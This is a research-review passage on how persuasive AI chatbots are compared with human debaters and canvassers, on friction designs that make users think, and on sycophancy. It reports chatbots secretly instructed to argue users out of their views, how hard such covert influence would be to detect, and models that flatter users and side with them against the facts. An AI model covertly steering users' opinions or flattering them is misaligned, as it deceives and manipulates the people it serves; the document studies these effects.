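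Earlier comparisons had mostly used online workers with little reason to try hard. This time the researchers recruited talented amateurs and competitive debaters and paid them by results. They found the amateurs through a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants, inviting roughly the best tenth. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policy positions that everybody would argue for. For each conversation, both groups earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone who matched the AI earned the full £15.

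| Human persuaders | Pay and incentives | Preparation | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour; £10 extra for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; top prizes of £250 to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | The tournament; four days' notice of the issues | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | Three weeks' notice; about 8 paid hours of research; about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
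| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; the same prizes | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Practice and money made the humans more persuasive. The tournament winners moved people one and a half times as far as the ordinary workers did, and the debaters did slightly better than the winners. But the AI moved people by about 13 points and was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's persuasiveness separately, the best human in the first two experiments was still 4 points below the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

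The format may have favoured the AI. Debaters and canvassers mostly practise by speaking, but here they had to type to strangers. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped people from using prepared answers. Nobody could start typing until the other person had replied. The results do not show how an AI would compare with a trusted friend, or with a good salesperson talking to someone face to face.

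### From opinions to money

The fourth experiment asked participants for money because they can move a survey slider without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, to raise money for the same charity. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

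Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI did better than the canvassers partly because it persuaded more people to give something (a difference of 6 percentage points) and partly because its donors gave about 13 pence more.

This was a useful check because earlier work had found that effects on opinions and behaviour need not go together, and that conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action. But the sums were very small and came from a bonus participants had only just received. Someone who gives away 40 pence of it may not agree to a monthly direct debit.

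### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by training the human debaters. Forty-three came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also go through their own transcripts, see how much each conversation had changed the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

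The debaters learned something from this. Their messages grew by 19 percent, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54 percent. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance. In an analysis that compares each group with the AI in its own experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards. (The 4.6 points in the table come from comparing them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

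The second attempt limited the AI's speed and message length. In the first experiment, debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers added a version of the AI that waited an average of 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 55 words. This version tied with the coached debaters. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the ordinary AI's in the same experiment, although its conversations had just as many turns.

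So the AI's lead depended on how much it could write in the time. The researchers' explanation for this has several steps:

1. A system that writes more, and faster, can fit more claims into a conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12.
2. People notice the loss of information more than any loss of charm. Ratings of the slowed AI fell by about 12 points for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much, and people found the slowed AI more human.
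3. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded more. Claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation between the groups' average effects, and did about equally well among the humans alone and among the AIs alone.
4. Once the analysis takes account of the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans is no longer statistically detectable.

The slowing experiment is strong evidence that throughput matters, because the researchers randomly chose who got the slowed AI. But they changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show whether speed or length caused the effect. The evidence that claims in particular matter is weaker. Nobody assigned persuaders a number of claims, and a high percentage is easier to reach with only 13 averages than with thousands of individuals. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the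 number of words, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

However, a rise of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, implies that the debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and fewer than 5 afterwards. They therefore tied with an AI that made more than twice as many. Humans may persuade more with each claim, perhaps because they choose their claims better or because the rest of the conversation also persuades.

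### Three reasons why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, and their data cannot tell them apart.

Each claim the AI makes may shift a person's view a little. For example, a resident might hear that closing the city centre to cars would reduce shops' trade, slow deliveries and shut the car park, and become slightly more opposed to the closure with each claim.

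A chatbot may instead persuade people by raising a point that matters to them. Facts about shops won't persuade a resident who cares only about ambulances, but a chatbot that makes 37 claims is more likely to mention ambulances than a human who makes four.

People may instead be responding to the number of facts itself, by the peripheral route described earlier. If so, the resident doesn't have to remember or even understand any particular fact to be persuaded.

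If the AI persuades people by addressing their particular concerns, designers could have it ask what worries them and then make two or three relevant points, which would have the same effect with much less to read. If people instead take the number of claims as a cue that the AI is credible, padding would persuade them too, and a large shift in opinion wouldn't show that they had thought about the issue. An experiment could separate these two explanations by giving some people many claims unrelated to their concerns and others a few claims that address them.

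The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on cues fade faster than those based on careful thought. The AI's long, rapid messages may also have given people less chance to think of objections, so its effect might be expected to fade faster than the humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that, which counts slightly against the idea that people merely responded to the quantity of what the AI wrote.

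### How long the change lasts

In September 2026 the researchers wrote to everybody they had tried to persuade. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

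The earlier studies found more persistence over shorter periods. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and DebunkBot's effect had not measurably faded after two months. The topic may explain part of the difference. Someone who stops believing that a government staged an attack may seldom hear the case for it again, while arguments about taxes or immigration are in the news every week. This is a guess, since no study has followed both kinds of belief over the same period.

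Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered the follow-up in advance, and the AI's remaining effect could plausibly be as small as 0.4 points or as large as 3.3. Still, a lasting effect is hard to explain by the common suspicion that participants in such experiments only want to please the researchers, since they would have little reason to still give the same answer ten months later. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and people who use chatbots every day could have many of them.

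### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these results come from paid participants, and in the political experiments the researchers also chose the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that this was a "critical bottleneck", because it was unclear how many people would choose to hold a long, demanding political conversation with an AI.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service to test how far a chatbot can change its users' views. The service resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the service, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret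 instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. It was told to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The others used the same service without those instructions. At the end, just over 500 of them, whom the researchers had picked at random, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

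The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a five-point scale, those effects are 0.05 and 0.49 points. On a scale of 0 to 100, they are about 1 and 12 points, and the overt effect is close to what AI achieved in the British experiments. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert chatbot by 1, though the covert estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

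The researchers had reason to think the models could change attitudes more than that. In a separate test with paid survey-takers, one conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and by 0.82 with Claude. In a pilot on the service itself, they told people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to defend it. That moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had fallen to 0.03 nine weeks after the pilot.

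### How much does rarity explain?

One obvious explanation is that many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the people with the covert chatbot. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest, along with suggested conversation topics about money. By the end, 60 percent had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

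If the other 40 percent did not move at all, the people who met the subject must have produced the whole average effect between them:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations per exposed person

The estimate of 0.057 assumes that the secret instructions influenced people only through conversations in which basic income came up. If the chatbot also slanted its answers on wages or taxes without naming the policy, those answers caused some of the effect, and 0.057 is too high for the conversations that named it.

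The 60 percent is also a generous count, because it includes conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income without arguing for its assigned side. By Velez and colleagues' stricter measure, the secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that figure gives 0.068 standard deviations. This estimate relies on the same assumption and describes the people who encountered the argument because of the instructions.

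Either way, the effect per exposed person is less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Low exposure could explain the whole gap only if about 9 percent of people had encountered the argument (0.034 ÷ 0.36), but at least five times that share had.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how little the covert chatbot said about basic income. It wrote 54 words on the subject in a typical conversation, compared with 212 from the overt chatbot. The covert remarks also came while people were trying to do something else. Repetition did not make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more. These results fit the British finding that persuasion depends on how much information a conversation contains.

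Some of the gap may also exist because the covert effect faded before the final survey, whereas researchers measured the overt conversation's effect within minutes. The covert effect was larger, at about 0.10 standard deviations, among people whose chats had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. Velez and colleagues picked out this group afterwards, based on what its members had happened to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

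### What a designer can expect

The experiments are a reasonable guide to what happens in a focused conversation that someone has agreed to have. A capable model with plenty of relevant facts will probably shift attitudes by about 10 points on average. A designer who wants the change to last should plan for further conversations and measure attitudes again months later.

The average effect on a whole population is that figure multiplied by the share of people who have the conversation. Suppose the drivers' association gets 2 percent of a town's residents to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes, and each of them moves by 12.9 points on average. Average opinion in the town then shifts by about 0.26 points (0.02 × 12.9). If the British rate of decay applies, the shift is about 0.04 points ten months later. The association would gain more by getting more people to talk to the chatbot than by making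 the chatbot slightly more persuasive.

Few people start political conversations with an AI themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up nearly 6 percent. People who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

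An ordinary assistant that mentions a policy in passing will therefore probably change very few minds. The same assistant may have much more influence on a user who asks whether closing the city centre is a good idea and then stays to argue. That conversation resembles the British experiments much more than the covert remarks, except that the user chose the subject. Designers can't assume that all ordinary use carries the same low risk.

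### Would anyone notice?

Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion on a scale that matters would be hard to hide. A chatbot can only persuade through what it writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it. Users may also react against covert persuasion. People who used the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

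Those reactions are a weak warning sign, though. The differences were only 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and detecting them required comparing about 2,000 people, which an individual user can't do. People with the covert chatbot also trusted the service as much as everybody else did and sent about as many messages. Grok attracted attention because its remarks were absurdly out of place, and a company that wanted to influence its users would presumably avoid such remarks.

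The effect on opinion would be even harder to detect. The researchers could detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations because they randomly assigned who got the covert chatbot. If a company gave its chatbot the same instructions for every user, there would be no comparison group, and opinion polls move by a point for many reasons. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. They expect it to be smaller on a more divisive subject. However, they tested only a change of instructions, and a company could go further by training its model to persuade.

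Auditing would catch some of this, since anyone can question a public chatbot. It would catch less of what political campaigns and covert influence operations do. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, both reportedly now use AI to text with voters. These conversations are about the campaign's chosen subject from the first message, like the ones in the paid experiments, and outsiders can rarely read them.

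## Does being challenged by an AI help people think?

The persuasion experiments measured how far people's views moved, but a person's view can shift 13 points with or without much thought. To study thinking itself, researchers test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, spot flaws in a text, or remember their own arguments. The results so far are modest. People usually work harder when a system makes them contribute something before or while it helps them, and they sometimes catch more errors. Researchers have not yet shown that this makes people better at judging arguments.

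### Answer first, then look

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement when someone is making a decision and pushes them to reason. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on their first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to advice from AI. People often accept such advice when it is wrong, and adding an explanation does little to stop them, perhaps because they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

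In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. With the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

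When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. Forcing raised correct answers on these meals from 8 to 27 percent, but people who had no AI got 49 percent right, so it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all the questions, the two kinds of design did about equally well (56 and 57 percent correct). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong but made little difference overall, people presumably also rejected some good advice. They relied on the AI less, but may not have been much better at judging when to trust it.

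Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three cognitive forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of five studies, but only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. *AI Watchdog* also reports no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in longer conversations. So it is unclear whether residents would better resist the drivers' association's chatbot if they first wrote down their own view of the road closure.

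### Which question to ask

Making people wait 30 seconds slows them down without challenging their thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of question. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan's steps, another to work out what would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

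People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered what-if questions. However, neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, and doing both exercises was no better. After adjustment for participants' traits, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions, the reverse of the raw result. The study is therefore weak evidence that examining assumptions helps. It does give a reason to distrust users' own judgments of what helps them, because people found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that got them accepted the most errors.

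### Six ways to slow a chatbot down

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared designs that add friction to every exchange, whatever the subject. They collected 73 designs from 24 earlier papers and found that most used one of three mechanisms: getting the user to contribute more, restricting access to the answer, or changing what the system writes. They built two GPT-4o interfaces for each mechanism.

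Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one paragraph with each of the six interfaces, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with no AI. After each paragraph, they rated their workload and how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. After an interview and 50 sums meant to clear their short-term memory, they tried to reproduce what they had written and to pick out one of their own sentences from four versions of it.

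| Mechanism | Interface | Rule | Ownership (1 to 5) | Memory, compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More from the user | Think Multiplier | The user writes at least 20 words and gets back about half as many at most | 3.9 | Better recall |
| More from the user | User Echo | The user drafts a tentative answer before the model replies | 3.0 | No clear gain |
| Restricted access | Hold Reveal | The user can read the reply only while holding down four keys | 3.0 | Better recall |
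| Restricted access | Timer Lockout | The user slides a control to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 | Better recall |
| Changed output | Less is More | The model writes one sentence per turn | 3.4 | Better recall and recognition |
| Changed output | Elenchus | The model replies only with questions | 4.3 | Better recall and recognition |

All six friction interfaces raised workload, time and the sense of ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot, where ownership averaged 2.0. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and roughly twice as long with Think Multiplier or Elenchus. Every friction interface took longer on average than writing without AI. Writing alone also produced the strongest ownership (4.7) and the best recall, at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.78 for Elenchus and 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot.

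The differences in memory probably depend on who composed the final text, since people tend to remember what they produce better than what they read. With User Echo, people stated a position, but the model could then write polished prose for them to adopt. Elenchus and Less is More never supplied a finished paragraph, so people had to assemble one themselves. One participant using Less is More asked for a thesis, then a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples.

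Other participants put their effort into getting around the rules. One met Think Multiplier's word count with long strings of single letters, and another pasted the model's earlier text back in. One participant was too busy coping with the "sudden loss of info" in the two interfaces that restricted access to develop ideas.

These results come from only 24 people, who reported their own sense of ownership and workload. Remembering a paragraph does not show that the writer reasoned well in it, and Chen and Gero did not assess whether any of the paragraphs were better argued.

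### Why the same questions helped some people and obstructed others

Elenchus used the strictest form of Socratic questioning. One participant found its questions helpful because they gave "directions on what you can think about". Another had already chosen an argument and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", but the model kept asking questions.

Chen and Gero attribute the difference to the stage each person had reached. If users have no position yet, questions stop them from letting the model choose one for them. If they have already worked one out, the same questions make them repeat that work. A person can pass from one stage to the other within minutes. The participant who wanted information also liked the idea of a system that asks questions while users look for ideas and gives examples on request.

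A system can't always tell which stage a user has reached. Someone who asks for evidence that closing a city centre to cars helps shops may have weighed the matter carefully or may never have considered the other side. A further question wastes time in the first case but may be what the user needs in the second.

### When the AI criticises its own suggestions

*It makes you think* tested the written provocations in the shortlisting tool. Twenty-four people took part, half with provocations and half without. They shortlisted either charities' grant applications or films for a family night of bad movies, thinking aloud as they worked.

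The main numerical comparisons showed no significant effect. People with provocations produced more varied shortlists, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the two groups took almost the same number of actions in the tool (155 and 152). On two questionnaires about reflective thinking, the group with provocations scored slightly lower.

The group with provocations was also less likely to report considering that an AI suggestion could be wrong. This may be a new form of overreliance, in which people see a criticism beside a suggestion and assume the suggestion has already been checked. But the two questionnaires had 30 questions in total, so one or two such differences would be expected by chance.

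The favourable evidence comes from what participants said. One realised that box-office takings measure a film's popularity, not its quality. Another had not considered that a new charity has had no chance to build a record. These remarks show that a provocation can prompt useful thinking, but not how often this happens or whether the shortlist improves. The researchers acknowledged that they had an interest in finding benefits, and discarded many of their initial themes after looking for other interpretations.

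Participants said they would pay less attention to provocations when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Some compared provocations to cookie notices, which people dismiss without reading. Participants who knew the subject sometimes found that a provocation told them nothing new.

### Earning the answer

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested withholding AI-written text until users had done some thinking. Participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week, using four summaries of research. With "Engage-to-Unlock", they started with an assistant that guided them but would not write for them. Once a language model found a position and a supporting argument in their own draft, they could use an assistant that did write text. Without AI help, all participants then judged eight AI-written passages about the same research. Half of the passages misreported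 evidence or drew conclusions that it did not support.

The experiment had 398 participants in four groups. One group wrote without AI, and another had a standard chatbot that would write text from the start. The Engage-to-Unlock group had to earn access to a writing assistant. The time-matched group started with the guiding assistant, and each member was scheduled to get the writing assistant when an Engage-to-Unlock participant had earned it, regardless of what the member had written. Comparing these last two groups was meant to separate the effect of engaging from the effect of waiting.

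| Average result | Standard chatbot | Time-matched | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of essay copied word for word from the AI | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging the passages | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Flawed passages both detected and correctly diagnosed | 38% | 45% | 44% |

People using Engage-to-Unlock wrote for almost five minutes longer than people using the standard chatbot, then judged the passages almost five minutes faster, so the total time was the same. They did not detect significantly more flaws, and across all groups people missed about half. When the Engage-to-Unlock group detected a flaw, they identified the type of error more often (90 percent against 78 percent), but this advantage was no longer significant when Su and colleagues counted every flawed passage.

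Working through the sources first may have made the later judgements quicker but no more accurate. The essays also contained fewer counterarguments than those written with the standard chatbot, which is unsurprising because the gate required a position and a supporting reason but not a counterargument.

The time-matched group copied about as little as the Engage-to-Unlock group and wrote for about as long, so delay and guidance together may be enough to produce both effects. Making access depend on the user's own draft seems to have added some prompts and saved about three minutes of judging.

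Even that comparison is uncertain, because the researchers recruited the time-matched group separately, after the other three. A timer fault also kept the writing assistant from 14 of that group's 94 members. People in the standard chatbot group never had the guiding assistant, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference from that group came from withholding text and how much from having the guiding assistant. The guiding assistant seems to have mattered, since the Engage-to-Unlock group sent it 81 percent of their prompts, and fewer than half of those who unlocked the writing assistant used it.

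### Who should do the questioning?

Conversation records show friction that nobody introduced for an experiment. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, analysed people working with AI on travel plans, data tables, literature reviews and charts. They scored each session by the quality of the result and the effort of the conversation:

productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

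Here *z* means the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session with a result one standard deviation better than average and effort one standard deviation lower scores 2. A language model graded the results. Effort was the amount of text the user wrote plus half the amount the AI wrote, assuming that reading is easier than writing.

The most and least productive quarters of sessions had almost the same rate of friction per turn, but differed in whether it came from the AI or the user. The AI spent 44 percent of its turns probing (asking questions to clarify or redirect the work) in productive sessions, compared with 27 percent in unproductive ones. Users probed more and corrected the AI more often when sessions were unproductive. Imai and colleagues concluded that an AI should ask its questions early, before the user has to repair a misunderstanding.

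The gap between 44 and 27 percent overstates the difference between the groups. The AI asked about 1.8 probing questions per session in both, but these made up a larger share of the productive sessions because those sessions were shorter. The formula also favours shorter sessions by design. Nobody assigned the AI to probe more or less, so easy tasks or clear requests could explain part of the pattern.

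Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, using summaries that Anthropic's software produced to protect privacy. They defined friction as anything that slowed progress towards the user's goal, including vague requests and the AI's errors, and found it in 49.7 percent of conversations. They counted it as productive when it led to clarification, refinement or learning. Friction was both common and often productive in topics such as debugging software and developing a brand. Such topics accounted for a disproportionate share of the work with serious consequences.

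In this study, some of the most useful challenges came from the users. When people responded to friction by challenging the model's reasoning, 81.5 percent of the conversations were productive, compared with 76.8 percent when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request worked less well.

The two studies suggest a division of labour in which the AI asks early on what the user wants, such as whether a trip has a fixed budget, and the user questions the reasoning in the AI's output. Neither study isolated the effect of an AI questioning the user's beliefs, so how far it should do so remains open.

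Both studies also relied on language models to label the conversations. Shao and colleagues refined their instructions for each label until the model agreed with them on ten sample conversations, so the test was small and not independent. People who challenge an AI's reasoning may have better conversations because they know more about the subject. A productive conversation also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone thought harder. Imai and colleagues point out that giving a student the answer immediately would keep the cost down but defeat the purpose of the lesson.

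### The people who need friction most may refuse it

Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people liked and trusted the AI, the worse they tended to do when its suggestions were wrong. On the full task of removing and replacing an ingredient, forcing raised the share of correct answers to these wrong suggestions from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could have been chance. On the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally, so forcing doesn't only help people who enjoy effortful thinking.

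In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use an AI tool that hid every second word of its ideas, revealed the words slowly, or described the ideas in cryptic metaphors. Some enjoyed this. One treated the metaphors as a "mini-game", and another used the delays to come up with ideas. But one designer, who copied the AI's ideas word for word when they were shown without these obstacles, rejected all three as annoying.

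Kocaballi and colleagues call this a trap, because the person who relied most on the AI was the least willing to accept a remedy. A study of six people can show that this happens, but not that it is common. All six also encountered the frictions in the same order, so tiredness may explain why another designer gave up at the metaphors, which came last.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem, including friction that adapts to the user and ends once it has served its purpose, like the gate in Engage-to-Unlock. People in that experiment reported more effort than those with the standard chatbot, but not significantly more frustration or disruption. However, the time-matched group found its assistant no more disruptive, so this does not show that adapting the gate made it easier to accept.

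Designers can also explain the friction to users. Kocaballi and colleagues suggest saying that a tool shows fragments to help people build ideas rather than copy them, so the tool doesn't look broken. They did not test whether this message would have persuaded the designer who copied everything. They also suggest having the AI share the work, for example with a button that makes it explain its metaphor.

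The most popular proposal is to make friction optional. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to turn it on and off or switch between questions and direct help, and since July 2025 ChatGPT has offered a study mode that works through problems step by step. Optional friction lets people skip it for tasks that may not need much thought, such as a routine email. But people may choose badly, as Ghosh and colleagues' participants did when they preferred the less effective questions, and those who rely on AI most can leave the friction off. Chen and Gero suggest following users over days or weeks to see when and why they turn it on, which would show whether people who copy heavily from the AI ever do.

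## Do people accept an AI that disagrees with them?

People tend to like and trust an AI less when it disagrees with them, although many change their minds anyway. This is a problem for companies that sell chatbots, because users who dislike being challenged can switch to one that never challenges them.

### Why challenge gets designed out

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate an answer higher because it agrees with them, training produces *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users when the facts or merits do not warrant it. Nobody has to intend this. For example, a product team might test a chatbot that questions users' plans, see satisfaction fall, and drop the idea.

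Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, argue that sycophancy can reinforce itself, because people return to sycophantic models they trust and their approval makes later models more sycophantic. Developers have little reason to intervene, they argue, because agreement keeps people using the product. The 11 leading models they tested affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more than humans did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

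Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and an AI reply that either backed the person at fault or agreed with the human verdict. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic model were also more certain that they had been right (by 1 point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by half a point). Stanford University (2026) reported that the researchers consider sycophancy an urgent safety issue for developers and policymakers.

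### Do people reward agreement or punish disagreement?

The 9 percent gap may exist because people enjoy hearing that they are right, or because they dislike hearing that they are wrong. In the first case, a company could always gain by adding more flattery, but in the second, it would gain nothing more from flattery once its chatbot had stopped objecting.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to separate the two because it includes an ordinary chatbot. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and gave the ordinary version no such instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to abandon its answer for a wrong or different one. The objective version was 82 percent accurate, the ordinary one 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent.

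In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. It was instructed to remain respectful, so some people may have taken the disagreement itself as disrespect. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small increase in ratings from flattery.

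Users of the objective version also ended up with no better emails, and they changed their opinions about as often as everyone else. They were, however, more likely than users of the ordinary version to become less confident in those opinions. A company that looked only at ratings and finished work would have no reason to choose the objective version.

An experiment by Hall and Hart had a similar result. According to the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an unmodified one. They liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.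 Hall and Hart treated the longer replies as a sign of mental effort, but people also write at length when defending themselves.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that AI will keep getting more flattering. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary AI, some chatted with a more sycophantic version, and the rest used no AI. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was borderline. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary AI in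 the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

These results suggest that ordinary chatbots already agree with people about as much as people like, so companies would gain little by adding flattery. The drift that Cheng and colleagues feared may have largely happened already, and designers who try to reverse it by adding challenge could lose users' approval.

### An agreeable chatbot can still change people's decisions

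The ordinary AI in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had used no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the AI to push the two sides further apart.

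Choices probably converged because even slanted conversations contained useful facts and some objections. They converged more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to chatbots expect some flattery and allow for it. The extra sycophancy in the third group weakened the convergence, presumably because it exceeded what people were used to. The researchers found no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept.

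Most of the tasks were economic decisions, though, and people may value agreement more when they are discussing their own behavior. Someone who has just fallen out with a sister needs more reassurance than someone deciding how to split money.

### What people say they want

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they expected of AI. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes another study whose respondents wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. It argues that the design of chatbots may be more to blame for their flattery than what users want.

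These answers may be sincere, but a survey makes people think about truthfulness in general, just as the 2002 telephone survey made them think about privacy policies. In a conversation, being truthful may mean telling the user that they behaved badly.

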